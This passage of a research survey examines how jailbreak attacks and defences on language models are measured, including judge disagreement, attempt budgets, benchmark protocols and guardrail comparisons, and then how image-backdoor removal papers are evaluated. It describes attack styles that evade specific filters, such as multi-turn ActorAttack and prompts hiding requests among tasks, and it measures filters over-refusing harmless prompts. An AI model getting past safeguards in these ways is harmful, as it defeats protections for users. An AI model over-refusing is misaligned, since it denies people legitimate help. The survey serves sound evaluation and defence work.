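| Informal check by a person | Not reported | About 42% |

Under the phrase list, a request counted as a success if at least one answer to it contained no refusal phrase, and some of these answers were incoherent text that included words from the request. The success rate was half as high when a language model, Qwen3-30B, graded the answers on how specific and convincing they were.

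Even the 50% needs care, because a judge also gets more chances to be wrong when there are more answers. Suppose a judge wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of harmless answers, independently each time. The chance that it flags at least one of $K$ harmless answers is

$$1 - (1-f)^K$$

With $f = 0.01$ and $K = 100$, this is 63%. If the judge read all 100 answers, an error rate of only 0.7% would produce a 50% success rate against a model that never gave a harmful answer.

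The manual check suggests that this is not the main explanation here, since the author who did it found successes for about 42% of requests and mostly agreed with Qwen3. But the check was informal and relied on that author's own idea of success. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the whole experiment or validate Qwen3 as a judge, and they acknowledge that their records don't fully specify which answers each judge received. The result is decent evidence that a single refusal can hide later failures, but weak evidence for any particular percentage.

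The number of attempts allowed can also reverse how two attacks rank. On Vicuna, an attack called rewriting scored 64% and one called DeepInception scored 32%, but rewriting could use up to 25 answers per request and DeepInception only one. When Nguyen and colleagues limited each attack to five answers, DeepInception scored 66% and rewriting 16%. They also reduced the number of separate searches that rewriting could run, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole change.

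Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks either at the same budget or at the same success rate. Counting answers isn't always enough to measure the budget, because some attacks do a lot of computation before they produce a single prompt. Default settings can also mislead. GCG can reach a substantial success rate in far fewer steps than researchers usually run, so they overestimate how much computation it needs.

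### Judges that disagree

Researchers have too many answers to read by hand, so they usually use a program to decide whether each attack succeeded. Beyer and colleagues compared two common classifiers, the ones released with HarmBench and StrongREJECT, on 5,269,564 answers. The answers came from ten attacks on 25 models, using 300 HarmBench prompts.

The StrongREJECT classifier gave consistently lower success rates, as expected from its stricter definition of success. The size of the gap varied, with differences of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models. A change of judge can therefore affect one attack's measured success rate much more than another's, which can change how the attacks rank. Some attack runs did not finish, and nobody labelled the answers by hand, so the comparison doesn't show which judge was right.

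Sometimes neither of two judges is consistently stricter. In the main experiment of Nguyen and colleagues, the preference-trained classifier found no successes for DeepInception on any of three models, while Qwen3 gave a success rate of 37.3%. For translation attacks, Qwen3 found almost no successes, while the classifier gave a rate of 62.7%. Readers can't correct for differences like these by subtracting a fixed amount.

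A judge's errors can also make a difference between two models look more certain than it is. Beyer and colleagues re-examined an OpenAI paper which reported that the company's o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than existing models. Using results read off a published chart, they compared o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. The automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's answers and 78.9% of Claude's as safe, a difference that would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. But the automated judge had been harsher on Claude than on o1. Human labels in the OpenAI paper's appendix gave 92% and 90%, a difference that would arise by chance 38% of the time.

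On 250 harmless prompts, o1's answer rate was 4 points higher, a difference that was also too small to rule out chance. Beyer and colleagues still consider OpenAI's overall conclusion sound, because OpenAI had larger internal datasets to support it. Outside researchers using only the public prompts could not have reached that conclusion with confidence.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with human labels for 6,642 answers from four models under five attacks. On a balanced selection, where guessing would be right half the time, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unmodified requests and 58% of the time on those of a larger Gemma model. Agreement among judges was not a reliable sign that they were right, because on some requests they were nearly unanimous and wrong.

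These figures come from answers that are unusually hard to judge. To save labelling effort, the researchers kept only answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. "Coin flip" therefore overstates how badly judges do on a typical batch. But flagged answers make up the success rate, so errors among them matter a great deal.

The researchers propose multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. If a judge gives an attack an 80% success rate and half of its positive verdicts are wrong, the corrected rate is 40%. In one of their comparisons, the correction moved an attack called Best-of-N, which can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, from first place to last. The correction is crude, since it removes false positives but does not add the successes the judge missed.

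*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) reported a more favourable result. Mu compared six judges, none of them Mu's own, on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. JailbreakQR has 400 answers, including refusals, and JailMeter-Eva has 330, with refusals left out. Five of the judges need a general language model, and Mu gave them all the same one so that differences between them would come from their instructions and scoring methods. Mu ran the sixth, HarmBench's classifier, as released.

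A judge called JADES was the most accurate on both sets, at 92.3% and 95.2%. It splits a request into smaller questions and checks how well the answer deals with each. StrongREJECT came second on both and HarmBench third. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, matched human judgments much less often.

Accuracy alone makes the judges look better than they are on JailMeter-Eva. People had labelled only 73 of its 330 answers as successful, so a judge that rejected everything would be 78% accurate. The published percentages imply these counts:

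| Judge | Answers counted as successes | Wrongly counted | Resulting success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 73 | – | 22.1% |
| JADES | 77 | 10 | 23.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 80 | 15 | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 85 | 30 | 25.8% |

More than a third of the answers that JailbreakBench's judge counted as successes were failures, but the judge also missed 18 real successes. These misses offset most of the false successes, so the measured success rate is less than 4 percentage points too high. Another attack might produce many more errors of one kind than the other. The errors would also offset each other less if an attack could try each request many times, because one false success is enough to count the request as broken.

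Each of the two datasets came from a team that also built one of the judges, and that team may have used the same definition of success for its dataset and its judge. JADES introduced JailbreakQR, so its win on that dataset is weaker evidence than its win on JailMeter-Eva, which a rival team built. Both datasets are in English and fairly small.

HarmBench's judge is right 88% of the time on JailbreakQR but does no better than guessing in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. JailbreakQR's easy refusals explain part of the gap, but the judge also did fairly well on JailMeter-Eva, which has none. The studies used different models and attacks and defined success differently, so a judge's accuracy in one experiment is a poor guide to its accuracy in another.

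Writing style alone can change whether a judge labels an answer harmful. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing the style of the answers in a dataset could raise a judge's miss rate on harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that judges could give different verdicts on repeats of the same task, and that the judges that agreed most with people weren't necessarily the hardest to mislead with superficial features.

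### The spread across an attack's settings

Many attacks can be run with different settings, and researchers tend to publish the result for the best setting they tried. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal argued in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (May 2026) that papers should also report how the other settings performed. They tested nine settings of PAIR and 36 of an attack called bijection learning, each on the same 100 HarmBench prompts, and used HarmBench's classifier as the judge.

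They propose two measures to accompany the best success rate. The first, the variant sensitivity measure (VSM), shows how far the best setting is from the average one:

$$\mathrm{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

A VSM of 0 means all settings work equally well, and a value near 1 means the best one works much better than the rest. The second measure, union coverage, is the share of prompts on which at least one setting succeeds.

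| Attack and model | Best setting | Mean of all settings | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR on Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning on Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning on Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

A later paper that used bijection learning as a baseline on Mistral-7B could report almost any success rate from 0% to 81%, depending on which of the 36 settings it used, without any error in its code. A badly chosen setting would make the paper's own attack look much better by comparison. For a company defending a model, the concern is that an attacker who can try all 36 settings will succeed more often than the rate for the best single setting suggests.

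Maple and colleagues argue that researchers should report results for every setting they test, including the best one. In response to the objection that only the best result matters because it shows what an attacker can do, they point out that different settings succeed on different prompts, so even the best result understates what an attacker can do by combining them. They don't ask researchers to test every possible setting, which would be too expensive.

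Both measures depend on which settings a researcher includes. Bijection learning scored between 49% and 81% on Mistral-7B with six of the 36 settings and at most 28% with the other 30. If the team had tested only those six, the VSM would have been 0.19 instead of 0.80. Union coverage can only rise as a researcher adds settings, and it accumulates false alarms just as repeated attempts do. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would produce coverage of about 30% after 36 tries, even if no attack had worked.

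The experiment also lacks a control in which the best setting gets as many attempts as all the settings combined, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between 81% and 100% comes from the variety of settings and how much from having 36 chances. The wide spread between individual settings doesn't have this problem, so it is the stronger reason to publish more than one number.

### When small datasets and imperfect judges are enough

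Beyer and colleagues also present arguments against their own position. Attacks are expensive to run, and requiring thousands of prompts would exclude many university groups. Small sets let researchers test ideas quickly, and they can be enough when the effect is large. If attackers break one defence on 90% of 50 prompts and another on 40% of a different 50, the gap is about six standard errors, so researchers don't need a larger dataset to be confident that it isn't due to chance.

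Researchers may also be able to use a small set of prompts if they choose it carefully. Beyer and colleagues cite work in which 100 selected questions gave a good estimate of a model's score on the full MMLU benchmark, which has more than 15,000. But MMLU tests general knowledge, and the prompts that are difficult for one jailbreak attack may not be difficult for another.

*GuidedBench* (2025) justifies its use of 200 prompts by resampling them many times and measuring how much the success rates changed. The average 95% interval was 6.21% wide, and gaps between jailbreak methods usually exceeded 10%. This supports comparisons between methods with very different success rates. But for a success rate near 50% with 200 prompts, the standard formula gives an interval about 14 points wide, so two methods in that range could still be hard to tell apart.

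A similar defence applies to imperfect judges. Language is ambiguous, no set of rules will cover every answer, and judges have improved as researchers have refined their definitions. Beyer and colleagues also note that image generation advanced rapidly while researchers used metrics with well-known flaws.

How accurate a judge needs to be depends on the size of the difference it has to detect. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of real successes for attacks A and B, but wrongly counts 15% of A's failures and 30% of B's as successes.

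| True success rates | What the judge reports | Order |
|---|---|---|
| A 90%, B 10% | A 82.5%, B 36.0% | Correct |
| A 50%, B 40% | A 52.5%, B 54.0% | Reversed |

The judge gets B's success rate badly wrong when the gap is large, but still ranks the attacks correctly. It reverses the ranking when the gap is small, and testing more prompts would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

However, a large reported gap does not always reflect a large real difference. Translation attacks ranked first of eight when judged by the refusal-phrase list, but last when judged by Qwen3. To catch such errors, Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing an attack or defence check about 100 answers by hand to confirm that the judge still works. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), which audits jailbreak defences, uses a similar check, in which three people review a subset of the judge's labels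 and settle disagreements by majority vote.

A check of 100 answers would easily expose a judge that is wrong a third of the time, but it is much less useful for attacks that make hundreds of attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a person who checks its verdicts on 100 of them has a 37% chance of seeing no error.

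## Did standard jailbreak benchmarks make defences comparable?

Since 2023, researchers have published at least four jailbreak benchmarks: AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. These made it much easier to share individual parts of a protocol, such as the requests or the judge. But researchers combine the parts in different ways, so defence scores from different papers are still hard to compare.

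### From one attack's test set to three benchmarks

AdvBench began as the test set for a single attack, GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes a model begin its answer by agreeing to the request. The test set contained 500 harmful requests and 500 harmful texts that the attack tried to make the model reproduce exactly. On the open model Vicuna, GCG got exact matches for 88 of 100 texts. A request has no single correct answer, so the team judged responses by checking them against a list of refusal phrases, and GCG succeeded on 99 of 100 requests.

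Some early defence papers also relied on phrase lists. In *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that one such list classified about 78% of hand-labelled answers correctly. AdvBench's requests had flaws too. Luo and Han (2026) note in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* that the set contains duplicates, and Mazeika and colleagues could fulfil half of the 20 requests they tried using a search engine. AdvBench also didn't specify how long answers should be, how many attempts an attacker gets or which attacks to test a defence against.

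HarmBench, released by Mazeika and colleagues in early 2024, settled more of these questions. It has 400 text requests and 110 that come with an image. The team fixed the answer length, made the model always choose the most likely next token, and supplied a trained classifier as the judge. They also set aside 100 requests for development and prohibited researchers from tuning an attack or defence on the other 410.

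Before choosing a judge, they tested candidates on three kinds of answers that are hard to judge: ones that refuse at first and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and answers to a different harmful request. Many judges from earlier papers failed this test. The team also found that several earlier papers had scored an attack with the same measure it was built to optimise.

HarmBench left researchers to make important choices about how to test their defences. Its first results covered 18 attacks and 33 models, but the only defences tested were those built into a model through training or instructions, so someone proposing a separate filter had no published filter scores to compare with. HarmBench also had no set of harmless requests. The team's own defence, R2D2, trains a model against GCG. It reduced GCG's success rate to 5.9%, compared with 31.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version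 of Llama 2, but helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR.

JailbreakBench, also from 2024, is smaller, with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. It specifies a threat model, instructions for the target models and a judge, and it stores the prompts that successful attacks produced. Another team can therefore test a defence on the same attack prompts without generating them again. However, these prompts were not designed to defeat the new defence, so a good result against them is only weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who adapts.

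StrongREJECT, from the same year, focuses on the judge. It has 313 requests and scores responses on whether the model refused and whether the answer is specific and convincing. StrongREJECT found that earlier scoring methods had greatly exaggerated how well many jailbreaks worked. Researchers still have to choose the attacks and the attacker's budget.

These benchmarks also define a successful attack differently. Suppose a model tries to write a program that secretly records keystrokes, but the code doesn't work. HarmBench counts this as a success because it is meant to measure the model's willingness to help, not its skill. StrongREJECT would give a useless answer a low score. Both definitions are reasonable, but a defence that makes a model's harmful answers less competent would look much better on StrongREJECT.

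### Mixing requests and judges

Five studies of attacks and defences show how researchers use these benchmarks. The guardrail study in the table, *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), appeared at a security conference in 2026.

| Study | Requests | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2024 | 60, some from AdvBench | Their own classifier |
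| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | JailbreakBench's 100 for six attacks, other collections for three | GPT-4o, counting only the top score of 5 |
| Maple and colleagues, 2026 | 100 from HarmBench | HarmBench's classifier |
| Luo and Han, 2026 | JailbreakBench's 100 | HarmBench's classifier |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2026 | 50 from AdvBench | Several, for comparison |

Only Maple and colleagues took the requests and the judge from the same benchmark, and they used a subset of the requests. Two studies used JailbreakBench's requests, but neither used its judge.

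Papers that propose defences also differ in how they test them. Of four from 2026, *ShallowDefend* tests long conversations, *AlcaTRAz* covers dozens of models, *TERM* focuses on three, and *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* reports separate scores for attacks such as PAIR, TAP and translation into Zulu. Nine papers are far too few to estimate how often researchers use a benchmark unchanged, but they show that standard tests have not produced a standard protocol.

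Researchers can have good reasons to mix parts of different benchmarks. Luo and Han chose JailbreakBench's requests because a set of 100 is small enough to run many times. They then compared four judges' verdicts with their own labels on 500 answers, including many that were difficult for automated judges. HarmBench's judge did best, with 82% accuracy on undefended models and 90% on defended ones. Xu and colleagues' classifier had been 92% accurate in its creators' own test but was only 71% and 75% accurate here. Keeping every benchmark intact would have meant using a judge that Luo and Han had reason to think was worse.

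### Four large comparisons

If papers' results can't be compared, researchers can test many defences under one protocol. Four teams have done this on a large scale, including Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in *PandaGuard*.

| Comparison | Attacks | Defences | Models attacked | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 9 | 7 | 3 | Bergeron |
| Shen and colleagues | 19 | 9 | 49 | Paraphrasing and semantic smoothing |
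| Wang and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 2 | GuardReasoner |
| Luo and Han | 19 | 15 | 2 in the main defence tests | Combinations of defences |

Bergeron uses a second language model to check requests and answers. Paraphrasing rewrites a request before the model sees it, and semantic smoothing rewrites it in several ways and combines the results. GuardReasoner is a separate model that reasons step by step before deciding whether something is harmful.

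The last row covers less than it seems to, because Luo and Han tested only 11 defences against five attacks. Testing every pair would have been too expensive, so they first tried all 19 attacks on undefended models and picked five to represent the rest. They also dropped four defences that reduced the quality of ordinary answers too much. They acknowledge that choosing attacks on undefended models could have missed one aimed at a particular defence.

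The four comparisons agree that no defence is best against everything. *JailbreakRadar* (2024), which tested eight defences outside the model, also found none that stopped every attack. But the best-performing defence differs between comparisons, partly because they tested different defences. Xu and colleagues' study predates WildGuard and GuardReasoner, which do well in the later studies. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Luo and Han tested Bergeron or paraphrasing.

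The tests also measured different things. Xu and colleagues collected prompts that had already broken the undefended model and checked how many got past each defence. Bergeron let through 11% on Llama 2, 17% on GPT-3.5 and 29% on Vicuna. The other teams measured how often attacks succeeded against the whole system, including the target model's own refusals. Shen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave the answer 10 out of 10. Even without an added defence, they found success rates below 3% for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, which left a filter little room for improvement. Their choice of judge mattered too, because a refusal-phrase list agreed with their language-model judges only slightly more often than chance.

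### The same defence with different results

Some defences appear in several comparisons, and their results sometimes diverge. A perplexity filter rejects text that is very hard for a language model to predict, so it should work well against GCG, whose added strings look like gibberish. Xu and colleagues found that the filter let through only 4% of successful GCG prompts on Vicuna, but Wang and colleagues found that it let through 62% of GCG prompts on Llama 3.

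The filter's threshold probably explains much of this gap. Wang and colleagues set theirs at the highest perplexity of any ordinary harmful request in JailbreakBench, so it rejected only very strange text. It also blocked fewer harmless requests than any other guardrail in their test. Xu and colleagues, who list the filter only as a "baseline" defence, tested a stricter version that blocked about a quarter of harmless requests on Vicuna.

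SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote on the answers. Wang and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 30.3% with SmoothLLM and 23.7% with no guardrail. The whole difference comes from ActorAttack, which spreads a request over several turns of conversation and succeeded 89.3% of the time with SmoothLLM, compared with 22.7% without a guardrail. The averages for the other eight attacks are 23.0% with SmoothLLM and 23.8% without it. SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of one of these, GCG, from 13% to 2%, and it also did well against GCG in Xu and colleagues' study. It seems to be useful against one kind of attack but poor as a general defence.

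The mix of attacks also affects how good WildGuard looks. Luo and Han summarise a defence by its average relative reduction in the attack success rate:

$$\text{reduction} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_a - \mathrm{ASR}'_a}{\mathrm{ASR}_a}$$

Here $A$ is the set of attacks, and $\mathrm{ASR}_a$ and $\mathrm{ASR}'_a$ are the success rates of attack $a$ without and with the defence. WildGuard, used to screen requests, achieved a reduction of 80% in Luo and Han's test. Applying the same formula to Wang and colleagues' results for Llama 3 gives 56%. Wang and colleagues included two attacks that unfold over a conversation, while Luo and Han used only single prompts. Excluding those two attacks raises the figure to 68%. Differences in the other attacks, the target models or the judges could explain the remaining gap.

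The gap is much larger for Llama Guard. When it screened answers, it achieved a reduction of 67% in Luo and Han's test but only about 8% in Wang and colleagues' when calculated in the same way. Wang and colleagues used an early version based on Llama 2, while Luo and Han used Llama Guard 3. A reader who saw only "Llama Guard" in two results tables could easily miss this difference.

Even within one study, a defence's score depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. The SequentialBreak attack hides a harmful request among other tasks in a single prompt. Against Vicuna with Llama Guard 3 screening the answers, it succeeded for 35% of requests when the attacker tried each of its three templates once, and for 97% when the attacker was allowed 36 attempts. Luo and Han allowed every attack in a category the same number of attempts, which makes comparisons within a category fairer, but the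 limit ranged from 5 to 80 between categories.

### Why no defence wins everywhere

Most defences check for a particular sign of an attack, which some attacks don't show. Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier, completely stopped two of Luo and Han's five attacks on Vicuna. It didn't reduce the success rate of ReNeLLM, which rewrites a harmful request and hides it in another task. That rate was 94% with Prompt Guard 2 and 91% without it. WildGuard reduced the rate to 60%, and the two defences together reduced it to 43%.

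Such results support layering defences. Luo and Han's most secure recommended combination screens the request with two models, adds a safety reminder to it, and then screens the answer with three models. On Vicuna and GPT-3.5, it reduced attack success by 97.4% on average. The screening models have 43 billion parameters in total and added about two seconds to each answer on the team's hardware. The combination also did well on two newer models and on HarmBench's requests, only 13.5% of which overlap with JailbreakBench's. The team reused the same five attacks, however, so the new test doesn't show whether the combination works against other kinds of attack.

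Delay and memory use also affect which defence ranks first. Wang and colleagues score each guardrail by averaging five measures, each scaled from 0 to 1: the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get past the guardrail, added delay, added memory, and wrongly blocked harmless requests. The original Prompt Guard ranks first. The version of GuardReasoner that screens requests has the lowest attack success rate of the 13 configurations tested but ranks last, even below SmoothLLM, which has the highest. GuardReasoner ranks low because it is slow and needs a lot of memory, and delay and memory make up 40% of the score. If the score counted only attack success and wrongly blocked requests, weighted equally, the version of GuardReasoner that screens answers would rank first.

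### Harmless requests need their own test

In Xu and colleagues' study, the tool Aegis stopped every successful attack prompt on Llama 2 but also blocked all 805 harmless requests, so the team left it out when picking the best defences.

All four comparisons check ordinary use in some way, usually with AlpacaEval, a collection of 805 everyday instructions. These rarely mention anything that sounds dangerous, so they may not reveal that a filter blocks too much. Wang and colleagues also used 1,000 requests from OR-Bench, which collects harmless requests that sound harmful. One version of SelfDefend, which uses a second model to check requests, wrongly blocked 22.1% of the OR-Bench requests, while no guardrail blocked more than 8.3% of the AlpacaEval instructions.

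XSTest has the same purpose as OR-Bench but is smaller, with 250 harmless prompts near the boundary. Of the four comparisons, only Luo and Han's reports XSTest results, and only for the three combinations they recommend. These are the results on GPT-5.4-mini, where the model alone refused none of the 250 prompts:

| Combination | Reduction in attack success | Change in AlpacaEval score | XSTest prompts wrongly refused |
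|---|---|---|---|
| Most secure | 100.0% | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| Best for ordinary use | 92.3% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| Smallest | 90.4% | −6.3% | 1.2% |

The smallest combination looks worst for users on AlpacaEval, which compares the quality of answers to everyday instructions, but best by a wide margin on XSTest, which counts refusals of prompts that might trigger a filter. A paper that reported only one of these tests could present either the largest or the smallest combination as better for users.

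Luo and Han say the refusals came from extreme cases, such as questions about a fictional character's credit card details, and that the high AlpacaEval scores suggest users would hardly notice. That may be true for a general chatbot, but it is less reassuring for a novelist or security trainer, whose ordinary questions may look like those extreme cases.

### Standard tests of whole systems

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, instead tests complete AI systems. It labels version 0.5 of its AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark a draft release. For text-only systems, testers first measure how safely a system responds to 1,200 ordinary prompts in twelve risk categories. They then apply jailbreak techniques and grade the answers by the same rules. MLCommons calls the fall in the safety score the "Resilience Gap". All 39 models it tested scored lower under attack than under normal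 conditions.

Using the same grading rules before and after the attack removes one common source of confusion. But readers still need both scores to interpret the gap between them, because a system with a smaller gap can be less safe. A system that falls from 95% safe answers to 80% has a gap of 15 points, while one that falls from 60% to 55% has a gap of 5 points but is much less safe.

The published results are also of limited use for choosing a defence. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* covers publicly available systems from leading vendors without naming them. Because the benchmark tests each system as a whole, a good score could come from the model's training, a filter or both. Isolating a filter's contribution would require testing the same model with and without it.

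In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that ranks the safeguards of named AI systems by how much an attacker would have to spend to break them reliably. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the first ranking covers four leading models, tested under identical conditions for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Cost is easier to interpret than a success rate over an arbitrary number of attempts, but the measured cost still depends on how good the testers are at finding cheap attacks.

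## How do backdoor removal papers choose their attacks, datasets and metrics?

Researchers who test backdoor defences mostly use the same few datasets and attacks, some of them from 2017. But they use different metrics, amounts of poisoned data and assumptions about what the defender has access to, so two papers' results can be incomparable even when they test the same attack on the same images. The evidence for this is unusually good because Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers by hand.

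### What 183 papers tested

The team collected the 181 papers on backdoor defences published at nine leading conferences, four on security and five on AI, between 2018 and 2025. They added two from elsewhere, on the defences STRIP and Fine-Pruning, because later papers often compare against them. For each paper they recorded the models, datasets, attacks, rival defences and metrics, the resources the defender needs, and whether anyone had tested the defence against an adaptive attacker. The survey also covers defences that only detect a backdoor or filter the training data, so its percentages aren't specific to removal.

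| Choice | What the papers did |
|---|---|
| Datasets | Over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10; about 20% used ImageNet-1K |
| Attacks | Usually one to five; none of the five most popular is newer than 2021 |
| Rival defences | Usually five or six; none of the most popular is newer than 2021 |
| Adaptive attacker | About 58% considered one (55% at AI conferences, 67% at security conferences) |
| Attack success rate | About 65% reported it at AI conferences, 80% at security conferences |
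| Clean accuracy | About 48% reported it at AI conferences, 39% at security conferences |
| Running time | About 5% reported it |
| How well the attack hides | 9 of 183 papers reported it |

MNIST consists of small grey images of handwritten digits, while ImageNet-1K has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The most popular attacks, both from 2017, are BadNets, which stamps a small patch on an image, and Blended, which lays a faint second picture over it. Of the 181 conference papers, 135 appeared in 2023 or later, so most teams could have chosen newer attacks.

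The paper's summaries sometimes overstate these counts. Its conclusion says 73% of defences were tested *only* on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which is hard to believe when most papers used three datasets. Its introduction says researchers almost never test against adaptive attackers, but by its own count more than half of the papers consider one. The count doesn't show how strong those attackers were.

More worryingly, many papers report the attack success rate but not clean accuracy. This is true of at least 41% of papers at security conferences, where 80% report the attack success rate and only 39% report clean accuracy, and of at least 17% at AI conferences. Readers of those papers can't tell from the two standard measures whether the defence removed the backdoor or broke the model. A low reporting rate for either measure proves little by itself, because a paper about detecting backdoors may have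 no reason to report either.

### Common ingredients without a common protocol

Familiar datasets and attacks have advantages. Small images take little compute to process, and a team that uses CIFAR-10 can in principle compare its numbers with many older ones, though differences in the rest of the protocol make this difficult.

Backdoor removal papers choose a poisoning rate, the share of training images that the attacker alters. Most use 1% or 5%, but about one in twenty uses 0.5% and about one in ten uses 20%. Many papers don't report how well the attack worked before the defence, so readers can't tell how much there was to remove.

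Defences also differ in what they need access to. ABL starts from a poisoned dataset and tries to train a clean model on it. NAD starts from a finished model and a small set of clean images. SCALE-UP uses only the model's outputs and tries to detect inputs that contain a trigger. Other defences require extra models or known examples of poisoned data. A company that has bought a finished model without its training data can't use ABL, however good ABL's scores are. A results table that ranks these methods by attack success rate compares solutions to different problems.

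Finally, a buyer usually doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor, so the defence will often run on a clean one. Most of the papers don't discuss what happens then.

### Sixteen defences under one protocol

Abad and colleagues then tested a selection of defences themselves, 16 according to the abstract and 15 according to other passages. The counts may differ because the list of defences has 16 names in 15 rows.

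The team used MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K. They trained three kinds of convolutional network, which build up an image from local patterns, and one vision transformer, a newer design. Besides BadNets and Blended, they used WaNet, which warps the image slightly, AdvDoor, which adds a specially computed noise pattern, and Narcissus, which leaves the labels of poisoned images correct. They set poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20% where the attack allowed it, and also ran the defences on models without a backdoor. Not counting two detection methods, 2,798 runs finished, and they took more than 170 days of computing time.

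On MNIST, NAD and PDB worked well. PDB plants a harmless backdoor of the defender's own to override the attacker's. Both reduced attack success to between 10% and 18% and kept clean accuracy between 92% and 99%. The picture changes on harder images. These are averages at a poisoning rate of 5%:

| Defence | CIFAR-100: attack success | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: attack success | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy |
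|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 20.5% | 61.8% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| PDB | 22.0% | 62.2% | No result | No result |
| I-BAU | 25.9% | 38.6% | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Metasift | 47.5% | 12.2% | 0.5% | 71.1% |
| BadExpert | 87.9% | 82.2% | 69.0% | 76.9% |

Without a defence, the team's results average about 74% attack success on both datasets, with clean accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-100 and 71% on ImageNet-1K.

I-BAU's attack success rate of 4.4% on ImageNet-1K would look excellent in a paper that reported only that metric, but the model had lost almost all its ability to recognise images. NAD's accuracy was 0.1%, which is what guessing among 1,000 classes would give, so the models had probably collapsed into giving the same answer to every image. Such a model has an attack success rate of 100% if that answer is the attacker's and 0% otherwise, so an average of 50% doesn't show whether the backdoor is still there.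 PDB didn't finish within the ten-hour time limit.

By contrast, Metasift, which picks out a clean part of the training data before training begins, was nearly useless on CIFAR-100 and by far the best on ImageNet-1K. This may be partly because the two averages cover different attacks. AdvDoor and Narcissus hardly worked on ImageNet-1K even without a defence, so the team left them out of that average. The averages also include only runs that finished, which is probably why BadExpert's clean accuracy is higher than that of undefended models.

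Weak attacks on small datasets can likewise make a defence look better than it is. On MNIST, AdvDoor and Narcissus succeeded less than 6% of the time against models with no defence. A paper that tested a defence against these attacks on MNIST and omitted the undefended result could report almost perfect protection even if the defence did nothing.

How well a defence works also depends on the type of model. On CIFAR-100, a defence called Trap and Replace reduced attack success to about 7% on one of the convolutional networks, but only to about 51% on the vision transformer. Most of the 183 papers tested on ResNets, which are convolutional networks, so their results would not have shown this difference.

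The runs without a backdoor show how much accuracy users would lose by applying a defense to a clean model as a precaution. On CIFAR-100, undefended models were right about 80% of the time. Accuracy was 72% after PDB, 68% after NAD, and 40% after I-BAU.

To measure how steady a defence is across datasets, Abad and colleagues propose a score called MADS:

$$\mathrm{MADS}_d = \frac{1}{E\,|D|}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\left|\mathrm{ASR}_{d,e}^{D_i} - \mu_{d,e}\right|$$

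Here $d$ is the defence, $E$ is the number of experimental settings, $D$ is the set of datasets, and $\mu_{d,e}$ is the average attack success rate across datasets in setting $e$. If a defence leaves attack success rates of 10%, 20% and 90% on three datasets, the average is 40% and the score is 33.3 points. A lower score means the defence's results vary less across datasets. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB scored closest to zero. But, as the team points out, I-BAU scored low partly because it wrecked its ImageNet-1K models, and PDB had no ImageNet-1K results to include. Because the score uses only attack success rates, it doesn't show whether a defence has damaged the model, a weakness it shares with the papers it is meant to improve on.

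The team ran each defence with the default settings in its official code. They consider this the only fair and realistic choice, and a defender who doesn't know the attack would struggle to find better settings. But most defences were developed on small images, and the team accepts that it probably underestimated several of them. The ImageNet-1K failures are good evidence that the methods don't work there unmodified, but weaker evidence that the underlying ideas can't work.

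The re-evaluation also adds another custom protocol. It leaves out CIFAR-10, which most published scores are based on, and applies the same five attacks to every defence instead of adapting them. It is also hard to repeat. Including preparation and failed runs, the study used a full year's computing allowance for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer, and few teams proposing a single defence could get that much computing time. Even a small check can be informative, though. When the researchers repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences.

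### BackdoorBench

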